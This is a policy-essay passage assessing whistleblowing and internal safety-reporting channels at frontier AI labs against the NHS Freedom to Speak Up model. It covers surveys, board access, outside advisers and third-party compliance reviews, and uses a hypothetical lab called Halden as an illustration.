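AIWI interviewed current and former lab employees and contractors and found that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. It gives no numbers. One insider who answered its anonymous survey said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee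 at that lab could attract attention just by learning how to report.

These comments fit the wider research, in which more employees feared getting a bad reputation than losing their job. But people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI also collected the comments before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study that found 82 percent of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared damaging their reputations. The figure shouldn't be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, since "AI workers" could include many people outside the big labs. Still, the finding suggests a problem with OpenAI's preference for raising safety concerns in ordinary meetings.

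A better survey may be coming. AIWI and Coventry University have been recruiting staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta for an anonymous questionnaire on what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

AIWI has to verify that survey respondents work at a lab without finding out who they are. It plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and to look for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. It promises to collect no metadata (data about how and when someone responds) but also says it will monitor metadata on survey completion. That contradiction might well deter a nervous researcher from responding. Because respondents choose whether to take part, the results will probably be better evidence of why worried people stay silent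 than of how many are worried.

A lab could find out more by surveying its own staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests a standard: at least 70 percent of employees agree, in an anonymised survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS, at about 62 percent, would not meet it. None of the labs seems to have published a comparable figure.

### Would these channels pass the hospital test?

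England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians struggled most when they had too little time. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for well-resourced investigators and OpenAI half marks, but it is hard to tell whether the labs have avoided the guardians' problem because none has published how many people handle reports or how long that takes. Bullying complaints took up much of the guardians' time. If the labs' hotlines also receive many of these complaints, OpenAI's separate process for safety concerns may be the most useful feature of its reporting system, because warnings about a model don't have to wait behind disputes with managers.

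The labs' channels are probably no more independent than the guardians, who also worked for the organisations they received complaints about. Anthropic's arrangement looks weaker, since the person who receives complaints there also approves the operations that staff complain about, which a guardian does not. At the hospital where Lucy Letby worked, senior doctors took their concerns to executives, who delayed calling the police. An employee who raises a concern with a lab's president or senior leaders risks a similar delay.

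OpenAI promises to tell staff when a review ends, and SB 53 goes further by requiring monthly updates for some employees. Neither requires anyone to fix the problem. NHS guardians couldn't order fixes either, but the NHS published how many cases they handled. Nobody outside the labs knows even roughly how many safety concerns their hotlines receive each year.

Some evidence suggests that internal reporting works in ordinary companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Internal reporting need not have caused the difference, because well-run firms may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. The study's measures would also miss a lawful but dangerous plan, which leads to no fines or lawsuits until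 something goes wrong.

### When the concern is about strategy

The comparison with hospitals doesn't fit a researcher who believes the lab should not train its next model, because there is no incident to investigate. Under OpenAI's policy, compliance would ask whether the right people had made the decision to train it with enough information, and they very likely had. OpenAI also asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible for most disagreements, since a lab could hardly function if every outvoted researcher could reopen the decision, but a company can debate a plan thoroughly and still make a disastrous choice. Anthropic's published channel would not take the complaint unless the plan broke the Responsible Scaling Policy.

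One remedy is to give staff direct access to the board. This could matter at OpenAI because its board can reverse management's safety decisions, according to Stelling and colleagues. The outside groups disagree about whether staff already have such access. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI's reading is closer to the policy's text, under which compliance decides whether the committee hears about a safety concern.

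Direct access to the directors would stop an intermediary from burying a warning. It would help less with concerns about strategy, which the directors have usually approved themselves. A written reply from the committee might still be useful, because the employee would at least learn which facts the directors had considered and could tell them about any they had missed.

Outside advisers are easier to arrange. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help people who hold back because they aren't sure the danger is real. For example, a tester at Halden could ask whether a half-finished biological-weapons test is ever good enough, then take the answer to a manager. But the expert can't see H3's results and has no power over the launch. Another opinion also adds little to an objection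 to the race between labs, since many experts have already given theirs in public.

Confidential interviews by independent reviewers look more promising. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders regularly check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, partly by interviewing staff. It cites earlier research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. The reviewer also approaches employees, so they don't need the courage to call a hotline. If the reviewer interviews a whole team, colleagues can't identify who complained by looking at who was interviewed.

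Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to hold back even then. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. At a company where most people own shares, they may also keep quiet together because a successful launch could make them all richer. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, interviews that staff can trust to be private, and clear instructions about what staff are allowed to say.

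The reviewers could leak the sensitive information they see, and a firm that wants the lab's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. An accounting firm would know how to run a review but might not understand the models, while a specialist AI evaluator would have the opposite weakness, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two.

The bigger limitation is that a compliance review checks only whether a lab follows its own rules. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from a review of whether those rules are good enough. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures kept people safe. A researcher's concern that the whole strategy was reckless would fall outside the scope of such a review.

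A lab could change that by letting reviewers also ask about the strategy and report the totals to the board. Suppose a reviewer interviews 40 of Halden's researchers, and 26 of them say that the company has no adequate plan for controlling the model after H3. The directors would learn how many researchers shared the concern, which they might never find out if the 26 each complained to a different manager, and no researcher would have to put their name to it. The directors could still decide to go ahead, especially if they thought a less careful rival would build the model anyway.
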